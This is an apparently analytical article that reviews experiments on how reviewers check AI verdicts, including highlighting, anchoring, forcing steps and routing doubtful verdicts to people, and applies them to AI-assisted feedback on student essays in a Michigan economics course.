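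Highlighting had little chance to expose errors in this experiment. GPT-4 was prompted to highlight the parts of a message that met the standard for effective praise. In three of the four wrong verdicts per interface, the AI called effective praise ineffective, which may have left little or nothing to highlight, so a participant would have to notice the good parts without help. A highlight could directly reveal the mistake only in the fourth case, by marking words that did not deserve credit. FeedbackWriter's model should make wrong negative verdicts easier to catch because it also lists failed attempts.

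There were also only four wrong verdicts per interface, so one person's over-reliance had to be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of highlighting in either direction. The researchers also made sure the AI was right on the first five tasks so that people wouldn't lose confidence in it, which may have encouraged them to rely on it later.

People needed only about seven seconds to judge a message unaided, while the expert who judged the Michigan essays needed about 22 seconds per rubric item. The messages had so little text to search that highlighting could not save time the way it might in a long essay.

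### Retrieved passages and AI explanations

Searching mattered more in an experiment at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each article came with five answers, such as where the study took place and what it found.

On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. To create the wrong answers, Irons and colleagues asked a language model for plausible but incorrect ones, then edited them to match the right answers in form and detail. For example, one article reported that leaving food out for predators cut attacks on the nests of capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53% to 22%. The wrong answer instead described a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings.

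Participants saw one of three kinds of evidence, with 54 people in each group. Only the first group could open the full article. The second saw the three paragraphs that a standard keyword search had found to best match the answer. The third saw an explanation from a language model that had been told to justify the answer.

| Measure | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
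| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Share of all answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI's answers, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

Both kinds of short evidence saved time, and the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. The explanation saved 20 seconds an answer, but the last two rows show a problem with it that overall accuracy does not capture.

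Those two rows are the author's arithmetic from the group averages, not figures that Irons and colleagues report. Let r be the share of right answers that people accepted and w the share of wrong ones. Since 70% of the answers were right and 30% were wrong,

share accepted = 0.7r + 0.3w

accuracy = 0.7r + 0.3(1 − w).

Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives

w = (share accepted − accuracy + 0.3) ÷ 0.6.

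For the explanation group this is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6 = 0.595, or about 60%. Putting that back into the first line gives r = (0.865 − 0.3 × 0.595) ÷ 0.7 = 0.98. The results are approximate because they assume exactly 30% of the answers were wrong in each group. But Irons and colleagues' own test supports the main conclusion, because the explanation group was significantly less accurate on wrong answers than either of the other groups.

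A more accurate AI would make this weakness even harder to see from overall accuracy. If only 10% of the answers had been wrong and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the explanation group would have had the highest overall accuracy, at 92%, compared with 89% for the full article and 84% for the passages. It would still have accepted 60% of the wrong answers.

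People who saw the passages also accepted significantly fewer answers than the 70% that were right, and by the calculation above they rejected about one right answer in six. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected answers that three paragraphs were not enough to confirm. In marking, a reviewer who did this would change a correct "met" to "missing" and ask a student to add something already in the essay. FeedbackWriter reduces that risk by keeping the whole essay on the screen, so a reviewer who finds a highlighted passage inconclusive can read on.

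Irons and colleagues separated short facts, such as a location, from complex answers that listed or summarised several things, such as the main finding. On the short facts, the three groups were about equally accurate. On the complex answers, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the AI explanation and somewhat more accurate than people with the passages, though the second difference could be due to chance. The explanation group's greater willingness to accept answers also appeared mainly on the complex ones.

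This analysis was exploratory, but its result is consistent with the difference between rubric items that can be judged from one sentence and items whose evidence is spread over the essay.

Two details of the experiment limit how far the results apply to teaching assistants. Participants in the explanation group read that "a different AI will check the answer", which sounds like an independent second opinion. But the model was prompted to justify the answer, although its explanations sometimes disputed a wrong one. People might defer less to an explanation if they knew it came from the AI they were checking.

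Irons and colleagues dropped an article from a participant's results if the participant was in the full-text group and never opened the text. In the other groups, they dropped an article if the participant opened the evidence for fewer than four of the five answers. They replaced participants who had two or more articles dropped. The results therefore describe people who opened the evidence, which most of Ding and colleagues' chatbot users did not do.

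### Why passages and explanations have different effects

Irons and colleagues explain their results with a distinction from older research on automation. A system can automate the search for information or the decision itself. Automating the search usually helps people. Automating the decision also tends to make them less attentive and leaves them knowing less about the case, so they are worse at noticing when the system is wrong. Showing participants the three passages automated some of the search and left the decision to them, whereas the explanation recommended an answer.

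The Carnegie Mellon results fit this account. In both experiments, a written argument made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Compared with the full article, the CSIRO explanation raised acceptance of right answers by about 7 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 33.

The passages did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones either. With passages, people accepted both right and wrong answers about 7 percentage points less often than with the full article, and they saved more than a quarter of the time. They seem to have become a little more cautious. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study with a similar trade-off, in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an AI's output reduced over-reliance but made people reject more right answers.

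For marking, this is a reason to show the student's sentence first and hide any written rationale until the reviewer asks for it. The evidence for that design is indirect, though, because a highlight can itself persuade the reviewer. A keyword search using the words of the answer chose the CSIRO passages, whereas FeedbackWriter's highlights come from the same model that gives the verdict and appear beside it. They may therefore make a wrong verdict look well supported.

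Some evidence from marking favours written explanations. Claire Labs' *The impact of GenAI explanations on educators’ grading and feedback practices* summarises a 2025 study by Li, Shan, Raković and colleagues, in which educators wrote significantly better feedback when given natural-language explanations than when given highlights of important words or no AI help. They were also much more satisfied with the explanations and more willing to use them. Their grading accuracy did not improve significantly. Educators who had used AI support did better on later tasks without it, but it is not known whether that improvement lasts.

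These findings are compatible with the two experiments. An explanation gives an educator ideas and phrases for her own comment, so it could improve her writing without helping her catch a wrong verdict. The summary omits the number of participants and the effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much to rely on the result.

The highlights in that comparison also differ from evidence links. Highlighting usually marks the words that most influenced a model's score, as *The X-AIssessment Assistant* (Keulemans, Meller and colleagues, 2026) describes. In the almond-milk essay, it might mark "substitutes", "demand" and "price" wherever they occur, without showing which criterion each word bears on, so a reviewer could check little with it. An evidence link puts a full sentence beside the rubric item it is supposed to satisfy, and the study's result is little evidence of whether that helps.

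Keulemans and colleagues showed seven teaching assistants at KU Leuven, in Belgium, a prototype that explained its score on each criterion in a short text. Although each explanation was concise, four of the seven worried about the amount of reading, and one said that the tool "will not save time because, you need to read a lot more". The concern would be greater with the Michigan rubric, where 40-word explanations for 35 items would add 1,400 words per essay. A highlight adds no new text, though it may lead the reviewer to read parts of the essay they would otherwise have skipped.

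### Attaching a verdict to each passage

How much highlighting helps can also depend on what the software attaches to the highlighted text. *EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a system for developers who use one language model to judge another's writing.

Ten people who had worked with language models reviewed AI judgments of short horror stories and advertisements. For one kind of text, they used an interface that gave each highlighted passage its own label, a positive or negative verdict, and a short reason. For the other, the interface also highlighted relevant passages but gave only one score and one justification for the whole text. They had 15 minutes with each interface to list problems with the texts and with the AI's judgments.

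Participants found an average of 3.4 problems with the judgments when each passage had its own verdict, and 2.3 when the text had one overall justification. Both interfaces highlighted passages, so highlighting alone cannot explain the difference. Participants said they had less to read for each judgment and could read it more carefully. They could also compare the AI's verdicts on similar passages from different texts, and most deliberately looked for inconsistencies.

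Marking software could use that comparison too. If the AI had accepted plain "substitutes" in one student's essay and rejected it in another's, a list of similar sentences with their verdicts would make the inconsistency obvious. Without the list, a teaching assistant who sees one essay at a time would have to remember the earlier case to notice the inconsistency.

The study is small, and it cannot show how many errors people missed because Kim and colleagues did not plant errors in the judgments. They counted a problem if a participant disagreed with the AI or thought it inconsistent, so the participant may sometimes have been wrong.

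Some results also favour the overall justification. Participants said that with separate verdicts they tended to lose sight of the "bigger picture", such as a text's structure and coherence, which resembles the complaint about item-by-item comments in the Michigan course. They also found fewer problems in the texts themselves, an average of 2.7 compared with 3.6 when they had the overall justification. That difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, separate verdicts could make teaching assistants worse at their main job, which is judging the essay.

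A second task shows why reviewers should be able to adjust a highlight. Participants tried to correct how the AI judged by giving it examples. With separate verdicts, they had to submit whole passages as the system had extracted them, sometimes several sentences long, while the other interface let them select the exact words they meant. On the horror stories, the corrections worked in 24.9% of test cases with the fixed passages and 37.7% with freely selected text. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the length of the fixed passages, since a participant's point might concern only a short phrase. On the advertisements, the fixed passages did slightly better (77.0% against 72.7%), and each of these four figures comes from only five people.

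### What trust ratings show

Developers often ask users whether they trust a system, but a high rating doesn't show that the interface works. In the CSIRO experiment, the AI's answers were equally accurate in all three groups. The group given AI explanations caught the fewest errors, yet it rated its trust in the answers at 5.4 out of 7, more than a point higher than either of the other groups.

People trusted the explanations about as much as the article or the passages, with all three averaging between 5.5 and 5.7. The extra trust was in the AI that wrote the answers. Across all participants, those who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers, with a correlation of 0.57. Irons and colleagues suggest that this could be circular, with persuasive explanations leading people to accept answers, the number they accept convincing them that the AI is accurate, and that belief leading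 them to check less.

Participants in Kim and colleagues' study described something closer to calibrated trust. When the AI gave a verdict on each passage, several worked out which kinds of judgment they agreed with and where the AI was inconsistent. One said that he did not trust the AI more but that "it is easier to verify my trust". When the AI gave only an overall justification, two participants did not check its judgments, for opposite reasons. One moved on whenever a text scored 100% and the summary seemed sensible, while the other ignored the justifications completely because he did not trust them.

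Signs that only suggest reliability have small effects, which can be misleading. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a physics calculation, the dose of a blood-pressure drug, or snake plant care. Some answers were right and others wrong. The screenshot included source icons, one of several statements of the AI's confidence, both, or neither. These signs appeared beneath the answer or within it.

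Participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and of wrong answers at 3.63, even though one wrong answer told them to water a snake plant every day. Among people who saw a statement of confidence, ratings were 3.77 for right answers and 3.62 for wrong ones. They were also 3.77 for answers labelled high confidence and 3.62 for those labelled low confidence. The label therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did, even though the researchers had assigned it without regard to whether the answer was right.

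The type of indicator had only a small effect on trust, with a simple confidence label and source icons scoring slightly better than a percentage. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect, while correctness had a very large one. Teaching assistants seldom find out that a verdict they accepted was wrong, because nobody tells them unless a student complains or a colleague marks the same essay.

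Participants saw a screenshot and could not open the sources, so the experiment measured how people respond to the appearance of evidence, much as Ding and colleagues' experiment with random citations did. A highlighted sentence is better than a source icon because the reviewer can read it in place. But a page full of highlights may still look like work that someone has already checked. One person interviewed by Warren and colleagues took high confidence to mean that the AI had verified its own answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that."

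Showing people how often a system is right does not necessarily correct such impressions. In Keulemans and colleagues' session in Leuven, three of the seven teaching assistants thought the AI would save time on formal criteria such as language and referencing style. One said of these, "You can almost blindly accept it." They kept this view after the prototype's small quality report showed them that the AI agreed with human markers less on language than on content. They probably relied on a general idea of what computers are good at. A warning on the relevant rubric item might work better, because the reviewer would see it while deciding.

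### Attention drawn to the flagged places

A reviewer who carefully reads every highlighted sentence can still miss problems in the rest of the text. The clearest evidence that AI comments affect where reviewers find problems comes from code review, in which programmers comment on particular lines of one another's code.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers, nearly all of them working professionals, carry out 72 reviews of small programs. The researchers had planted 48 problems in these programs, including overly long functions, misleading documentation and logical errors. In a third of the reviews, developers worked from scratch. In another third, they started from a review by GPT-4, which they could edit, cut or extend. In the rest, they started from a review that pointed out every planted problem. The developers thought an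 AI had written this review too, but the AI had only rephrased the researchers' comments.

Developers who started from the GPT-4 review kept 89% of the issues it raised. Their finished reviews averaged 11.8 issues, compared with 7.7 in reviews written from scratch, and were 28 sentences long instead of 16. But the extra issues were mostly minor, and developers in both conditions reported a median of 50% of the planted problems. GPT-4 had already listed 42% of those problems on average, so the developers added very few of the rest. In one program, GPT-4 missed a serious mistake in which a conversion to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of base 16.

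Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI's review drew developers to the lines it commented on. The spread of the developers' comments supports this, since the reviews written from scratch commented on 484 different lines in total, and the reviews that started from GPT-4's commented on 371. Developers working alone noticed different things from one another, while those with the AI's review tended to stay near its comments.

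The 50% result is weaker evidence of lost attention than it first appears. Suppose that developers had searched just as well as they did alone, and that GPT-4's finds were a random selection of the planted problems. The developers would then have found half of the 58% that GPT-4 had missed, for a total of

0.42 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.71.

They fell well short of that 71%. But GPT-4 may have found mainly easy problems that developers would have caught anyway. If they would have caught everything it found, the total would have stayed at 50% with no loss of attention. The total to expect without any loss of attention is probably somewhere between 50% and 71%. Developers also kept searching, and their reviews contained on average nearly five issues that had not been in GPT-4's.

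The AI review also did not save time. Even developers who received the complete list of planted problems took about as long as those who worked alone, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. They were no more confident in the finished review, either. A teaching assistant with 35 AI verdicts would likewise have to understand and check each one, although highlighting the text a verdict rests on should make each check shorter.

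The same thing could happen with essays, because a reviewer has less reason to look closely at a paragraph without highlights. Kim and colleagues' click records offer some support for this. Participants opened the detailed view of a text 21 times on average when each passage had its own verdict, and 34 times when they had only an overall justification. Opening the detailed view less often saves effort, as highlighting is meant to do, but it also gives reviewers fewer chances to notice something the AI overlooked.

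Neither study recorded where people looked. The code reviews show where developers commented, but developers may also have read other lines carefully without commenting. Eye tracking could distinguish those lines from ones they skipped. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used it for a related question in code review, whether people read code differently when a highlighted header labels it as AI-written. Some participants saw a segment with the header and others saw it without, so the researchers could compare attention to identical code.

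An experiment on marking could use the same design. Half of the teaching assistants would see a paragraph highlighted, and half would see it plain. The next paragraph would contain a planted mistake for both groups. If those who saw the highlight spent less time on the next paragraph and missed the mistake more often, the highlight would be the likely cause.

Tufano and colleagues instead suggest showing the AI's review only after the human reviewer has submitted her own. This remedy does not depend on how the AI's comments look.

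## Deciding when the reviewer sees the AI's judgment

FeedbackWriter shows teaching assistants the AI's verdicts as soon as they open an essay, which is the reverse of what Tufano and colleagues suggest. This timing matters because people tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, an effect known as anchoring.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how strong the effect can be. They had crowdworkers label 200 quotes from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, choosing from 20 themes such as mistrust or the influence of family. Five people labelled each quote. When people worked without help, a majority of the five chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had picked. When people could see GPT-4's labels, a majority chose 81% to 87% of them. Complete agreement with GPT-4's labels rose from 8% to 38% when the form highlighted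 them in advance.

The suggestions saved no time. People spent 54 seconds on a quote without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though some of the extra time went to a question about how helpful the suggestions were. The themes have no single right answer, so some people may have improved their labels by following GPT-4. But labels from people who saw the suggestions can mislead whoever evaluates the AI. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A course that judges its marking model by how often teaching assistants leave its verdicts unchanged has the same problem.

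### Four orders of work

Marking software could show the AI's verdict from the start, or show only the linked sentences until the reviewer asks for the verdict. It could also require the reviewer to give her own verdict first, then show the AI's beside it, either every time or only when the two differ.

| Order | Time | Error it guards against | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI verdict first | Least, if she checks quickly | Her own oversights | She anchors on the verdict and lets a wrong "met" pass |
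| Passages first, verdict on request | Reading the linked sentences, plus a click for each verdict she wants | Accepting a verdict without reading the text | The model overlooked a passage, or she asks for every verdict immediately |
| Own verdict first, then comparison | A full unaided judgment, plus the comparison | Anchoring on the AI | She clings to her first answer, or enters verdicts carelessly to reveal the AI's |
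| AI shown only where it disagrees | A full unaided judgment, plus the disputed items | Her own slips, without 35 AI verdicts to read | She and the AI make the same mistake, so nothing appears |

The Michigan expert took about 13 minutes an essay to reach verdicts unaided, which is a rough guide to the time the last two orders require. Forty essays would take nearly nine hours, before any comparison or writing. Teaching assistants who mark without AI already do this work, so using these orders mostly means giving up time the AI might have saved.

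Showing the AI only where it disagrees keeps the comparison short, but its weakness is easy to underestimate. Suppose that the reviewer and the AI are each wrong on 15% of items and that their errors are unrelated. Out of 35 items, they disagree on

2 × 0.15 × 0.85 × 35 = 8.9

and are both wrong on

0.15 × 0.15 × 35 = 0.8.

If the reviewer also makes half of the AI's errors, the two disagree on only 5.3 items and are both wrong on 2.6. The review now looks smoother but misses three times as many errors. The 15% is close to GPT-4o's actual error rate against the Michigan expert, but the reviewer's rate and the overlap are hypothetical.

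A designer could also combine orders by having the software highlight the linked sentences in a neutral colour, take the reviewer's verdict, and then reveal the AI's. The reviewer would keep most of the help with searching and still judge the text for herself, although the highlights would steer her towards the passages the model chose. The Michigan assistants were mainly worried about wrong "met" verdicts, but the software would have to hide every verdict, because if it hid only the "met" ones, the reviewer could tell that a blank meant "met".

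### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a step at the moment of decision that interrupts a quick judgment and makes a person think it through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists, a pause during diagnosis, and a rule requiring doctors to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

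Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested such steps on AI advice before chatbots were common. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, with reasons, and identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. It erred when it failed to recognise that ingredient in the photograph, much as a marking model can overlook a paragraph.

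In two of the designs, people saw the suggestion immediately. The other three designs with AI each added a forcing step. In one, people had to click to see the suggestion. In another, they had to choose for themselves and then revise. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image.

| Measure | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
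|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Seeing wrong advice immediately lowered people's accuracy by 41 percentage points, and the forcing steps reduced that loss by 19 points. The steps made no difference to accuracy over all questions, which suggests that people also made less use of right advice. The averages imply that accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. The three steps did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether choosing an answer before seeing the advice works better than having to click or wait for it.

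People found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI's advice was wrong. On the full task of choosing both ingredients, the forcing designs clearly helped only people who enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, their success rate rose from 2% to 11%. Everyone else's rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

A step that is tolerable once can become impractical when software repeats it for every rubric item. A 30-second wait before each of 35 verdicts would add 17.5 minutes to the review of an essay, longer than the Michigan expert took to judge one.

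### Who goes first when the AI is a language model

Later experiments with language models complicate the case for making people answer first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases each and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. One group could use the AI from the start. The other group answered using ordinary reference sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its comparison of their view with its own, and revised or kept their answers.

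The doctors who answered first scored 75% before they saw the AI's view and 82% afterwards. Those who had the AI from the start scored 85%. The difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance, but the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points. The AI-first group also took less time per case, 631 seconds compared with 688, though this too could be due to chance.

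But the AI alone averaged 87%, well above the doctors' unaided 75%, so anchoring on its answers would usually have helped. The overall scores don't show how each group did when the AI was wrong, and a reviewer is there to catch those cases. The scores for diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after the doctor consulted the AI, although they rose in 52.

A reviewer who answers before seeing the AI's judgment can anchor on her own answer. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports that doctors' correct first answers rarely became wrong after they saw the AI's. The right diagnosis was among their top three in 57.5% of cases with the AI and 37.2% without it. However, GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%, so the doctors seem to have left much of its correct advice unused. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that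 accountants record an estimate before seeing any AI output, but leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance or reinforces a wrong first answer.

The AI can also anchor on the person. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. In a sample of cases where the AI had received those answers, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in matched cases where it had not. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports a similar loss of independence in AI judges that were given a score from an earlier round. Marking software should therefore store the AI's verdict before the reviewer enters hers, or at least leave hers out of the request to the AI. Otherwise, the AI's verdict may be partly based on her own.

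### Rules in the software and habits of the reviewer

FeedbackWriter's scores and feedback boxes start empty, so nothing reaches the student by default. Lu and colleagues left the feedback boxes empty to discourage over-reliance. The AI's verdicts, however, are already filled in and stand unless the teaching assistant changes them.

This default protects students well from a bad comment but poorly from a wrong "met". If the AI accepts plain "substitutes", the box stays empty whether the teaching assistant agrees or does nothing, and the student isn't told that the answer is incomplete.

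An empty box also doesn't show whether anyone checked the item. The Michigan assistants evaluated 24,853 rubric items with FeedbackWriter and wrote 6,121 comments, so at least three-quarters of the items had no comment of their own. A third setting for each verdict, "not yet checked", would distinguish items the reviewer had considered from items she had skipped. She would have to click once per item, and she could still click without reading.

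The assistants said they judged each item before consulting the AI. FeedbackWriter doesn't require this, and a coloured verdict beside the essay makes it hard to do. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool for evaluating documents such as grant proposals and research papers one criterion at a time. Reviewers must complete their own evaluation before the tool reveals the AI's. It then shows the two side by side and highlights the differences. For each criterion, it also gives the AI's justification, excerpts from the document and the guideline that applies.

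Zhang and colleagues demonstrate DOCUEVAL on one simulated review of a research paper. They report no study with reviewers, so the number of errors the rule prevents is still unknown.

Software can enforce only that a reviewer enters something. She could mark all 35 items "met", reveal the AI's verdicts and copy them. Under the protocol in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, the accountant has to record a conclusion, the main evidence considered and their confidence from 0 to 100%. In marking, the software could require the reviewer to select the sentence that settles each item, which is harder to fake than a verdict and gives her something to compare with the AI's link. That would be too slow for a whole rubric, but it might be worthwhile for the few items the AI often gets wrong.

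### Sending only the doubtful verdicts to a person

Another way to save time is to accept the AI's confident verdicts automatically and send only the doubtful ones to a reviewer. This requires a good measure of doubt, and running the same judgment many times is a poor one. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that averaging repeated calls made a score more stable but no more accurate. If a model wrongly accepts plain "substitutes" in all twenty of twenty runs, the error will look like a confident verdict.

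Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, developed a better measure for panels of AI judges that choose between two options. It combines three warning signs:

- U is high when the panel as a whole has no clear preference.
- C is high when individual judges are unsure, or confidently contradict what the others' answers predict.
- S is high when verdicts shift after a change that should not matter much, such as swapping the order of the answers or rewording the rubric.

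Each sign becomes a percentile, so 0.84 means that the sign is at least as strong as on 84% of comparison items. The risk score is

risk = 1 − [(1 − U)(1 − C)(1 − S)]^(1/3).

For one item that the panel got wrong, the percentiles were 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, which gives 1 − (0.159 × 0.222 × 0.246)^(1/3) = 0.79. Software would send that item to a person.

Ba and colleagues tested the score on five sets of questions by checking how often the panel's majority was wrong in the lowest-risk half of the items. The score beat four simpler measures on all five sets. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows what share of the panel's errors a person would miss by reviewing only the riskier half.

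| Task | Panel wrong, all items | Panel wrong, lowest-risk half | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which chatbot answer people prefer | 34.3% | 19.5% | 28% |
| Spotting invented content | 19.4% | 7.9% | 20% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 23.0% | 6.2% | 14% |
| Following instructions | 37.1% | 23.8% | 32% |
| Following prompts, judged on several dimensions | 21.0% | 16.0% | 38% |

Even if reviewers corrected every error in the riskier half, between about one in seven and two in five of the errors would therefore remain. The last row is based on only 40 test items in each trial.

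The measure can catch some errors that the judges share. On one question, every judge chose the wrong chatbot answer, but their verdicts were so sensitive to the order of the answers that the risk score reached 0.97. An error that persists when the order or wording changes is much harder to catch. If all the judges think that "substitutes" is enough, they will agree with one another, express high confidence and give the same verdict however the rubric is worded. Ba and colleagues warn that a low score does not guarantee a correct verdict, particularly when judges share biases.

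None of these tasks was essay marking, and the method needs many model calls. On the two smallest sets, five judges each assessed every item under six conditions. The same setup would take 1,050 calls for an essay with 35 rubric items, while FeedbackWriter makes about a hundred.

Designers also have to decide what the software shows the reviewer for a doubtful item. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found that people in a wildlife conservation task judged more accurately when they were told that the AI had deferred to them but were not shown its prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a setup closer to a rubric, in which clinicians saw some of the AI's predictions but not others. Hiding the unreliable predictions partly offset the harm from wrong advice, but it increased false negatives, so clinicians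 missed more of what was there. A teaching assistant might similarly take a blank verdict to mean that there is no problem.

A course can also choose which AI judgments to review based on how much an error would matter. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) found a correlation of 0.97 between AI and human totals on handwritten university exams, but still advises against letting the AI replace the instructor for students near a grade boundary, where a small disagreement can change the grade. In feedback on a draft, the equivalent might be a comment about an idea that the rest of the essay depends on, such as the difference between demand and quantity demanded.

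### Carrying a correction over to similar work

Reviewers with many submissions see the same mistakes repeatedly. *REVA* (Tang, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses this repetition to speed up the review of AI-written feedback on programming exercises. An instructor can highlight faulty code and turn it into a filter, such as "Misconception about list concatenation". REVA then moves matching submissions to the front of the queue, so she can deal with one kind of mistake at a time.

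When the instructor revises a comment, REVA also uses a language model to infer the purpose of the change and the kind of code and feedback it applies to. The model then drafts the same change for other submissions that fit. The instructor sees each proposed change when she reaches that submission, and accepts or rejects it.

Twelve people with teaching experience used REVA for 20 minutes and a version without these two features for another 20.

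| Measure | Without the features | REVA |
|---|---|---|
| Comments reviewed | 18.9 | 20.7 |
| Seconds per comment | 88.9 | 79.7 |
| Seconds before the first action on a new submission | 29.8 | 18.7 |
| Revisions made | 26 | 44 |
| Student misconceptions that the feedback covered | 55% | 86% |
| Misconceptions named in the feedback that were real | 71% | 90% |

The last four differences were statistically significant. Participants worked only slightly faster, but two researchers who rated a sample of 89 comments found the feedback noticeably better. The study can't separate the effect of the reordered queue from that of the copied corrections. The exercises were also short Python functions, in which a missing return statement is much the same mistake every time, while mistakes in essays vary more.

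Accepting each copy separately is a safeguard only if the instructor looks at the submission again. One participant liked not having to go through each program entirely and said, "I can just accept the propagation revision." Others began using the copies as a guide to where to look, which meant they were now anchoring on their own earlier correction.

Suppose a teaching assistant wrongly changes "missing" to "met" for an essay that calls oat milk an "alternative" to almond milk. The software then proposes the same change for 40 other essays that use the word. If she accepts it in three-quarters of them, one mistake becomes 31. Grouping those essays in the queue makes the mistake harder to notice, because she sees the same proposal repeatedly with no contrasting case in between. The verdicts are also consistent, so comparing similar sentences across essays would not reveal the mistake.

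A correct change can also be applied where it doesn't belong. The teaching assistant might reasonably accept "shoppers now buy oat milk as an alternative" because the sentence is clearly about consumers. If the model keeps only the word "alternative", it will propose the same change for essays with no mention of consumers.

REVA logs where it has reused a revision. Marking software could use such a log to reopen every copy when a reviewer withdraws the original. It could also show the student's sentence beside each proposed change and ask a second person to approve any correction that would affect many essays.

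These safeguards would not help if the AI learned from corrections directly. Lu and colleagues suggest that a future system could adapt to teaching assistants' edits as they work. A mistaken correction could then alter later verdicts without producing any copies for a reviewer to reject. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) finds that grades given earlier in a session biased the model's later ones and recommends grading each submission in a separate session.

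## How teaching assistants and teachers use AI drafts in real courses

Lu and colleagues tested FeedbackWriter with all 354 students and all 11 teaching assistants in the Michigan economics course from January to April 2025. For each of two assignments, students wrote a draft, received feedback and revised. They could then take an optional test on the economics involved.

Each teaching assistant was responsible for one section of the course. Lu and colleagues randomly chose which of them would use FeedbackWriter for the first assignment, and the rest used a comparison tool. For the second assignment, the groups swapped tools. The comparison tool had the same layout and let teaching assistants attach comments to selected passages. It also linked to a spreadsheet with the same rubric and the instructors' stock comments, but it offered no AI highlights, verdicts or comments.

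### Better revisions, but no difference on the test

| Measure | FeedbackWriter | Comparison tool |
|---|---|---|
| First-draft score | 47% | 50% |
| Final-draft score | 69% | 67% |
| Average gain, in percentage points | 23 | 17 |
| Score on the later test | 59% | 56% |
| Comments per first draft, assignment 1 | 10.5 | 6.6 |
| Comments per first draft, assignment 2 | 15.1 | 7.5 |
| Words of feedback per essay | 286 | 157 |
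| Share of rubric items covered | 19.5% | 16.5% |
| Feedback specific enough to act on | 89.3% | 75.8% |
| Feedback that guides without giving the answer | 92.6% | 82.3% |
| Feedback with accurate content | 97.6% | 96.0% |

After adjusting for first-draft quality and other differences, Lu and colleagues estimate that FeedbackWriter raised final-draft scores by 5 percentage points, or about two rubric items. They report an effect size of half a standard deviation (d = 0.50) and compare it to moving a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile. That comparison may overstate the gain. Final scores had a standard deviation of 17 points, so a 5-point gain is only 0.29 standard deviations, which would move a student to about the 62nd percentile. The larger figure presumably uses the smaller spread that remains after adjusting for differences between students.

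The result may also be less certain than stated. Whole sections received one tool or the other, so the comparison rests on 22 combinations of teaching assistant and assignment rather than 354 separately randomised students. Swapping the tools cancels out lasting differences in skill between teaching assistants, but it doesn't cancel out the effect of a teaching assistant who happened to do unusually well on one assignment.

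Test scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. The 3-point gap in the table is about what the mix of test-takers would produce, because scores on the second test were about 35 points lower and that test made up 59% of the comparison group's results but 49% of the FeedbackWriter group's. Lu and colleagues suggest that one revision gives a student too little practice with each concept to measurably affect test scores.

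The additional feedback seems to consist mostly of longer comments on each item. The word count rose by 82%, but coverage rose by 3 percentage points, or about one item in 35. GPT-4.1 rated the qualities in the last three rows, and its ratings agreed well with two researchers' ratings of a sample.

Lu and colleagues report that grading took about as long with FeedbackWriter as with the other tool, although one teaching assistant thought that feedback would be "much quicker with the AI". With FeedbackWriter, the teaching assistants spent much of their time checking suggestions one by one and editing them by hand, but they also wrote more feedback, which is useful to students.

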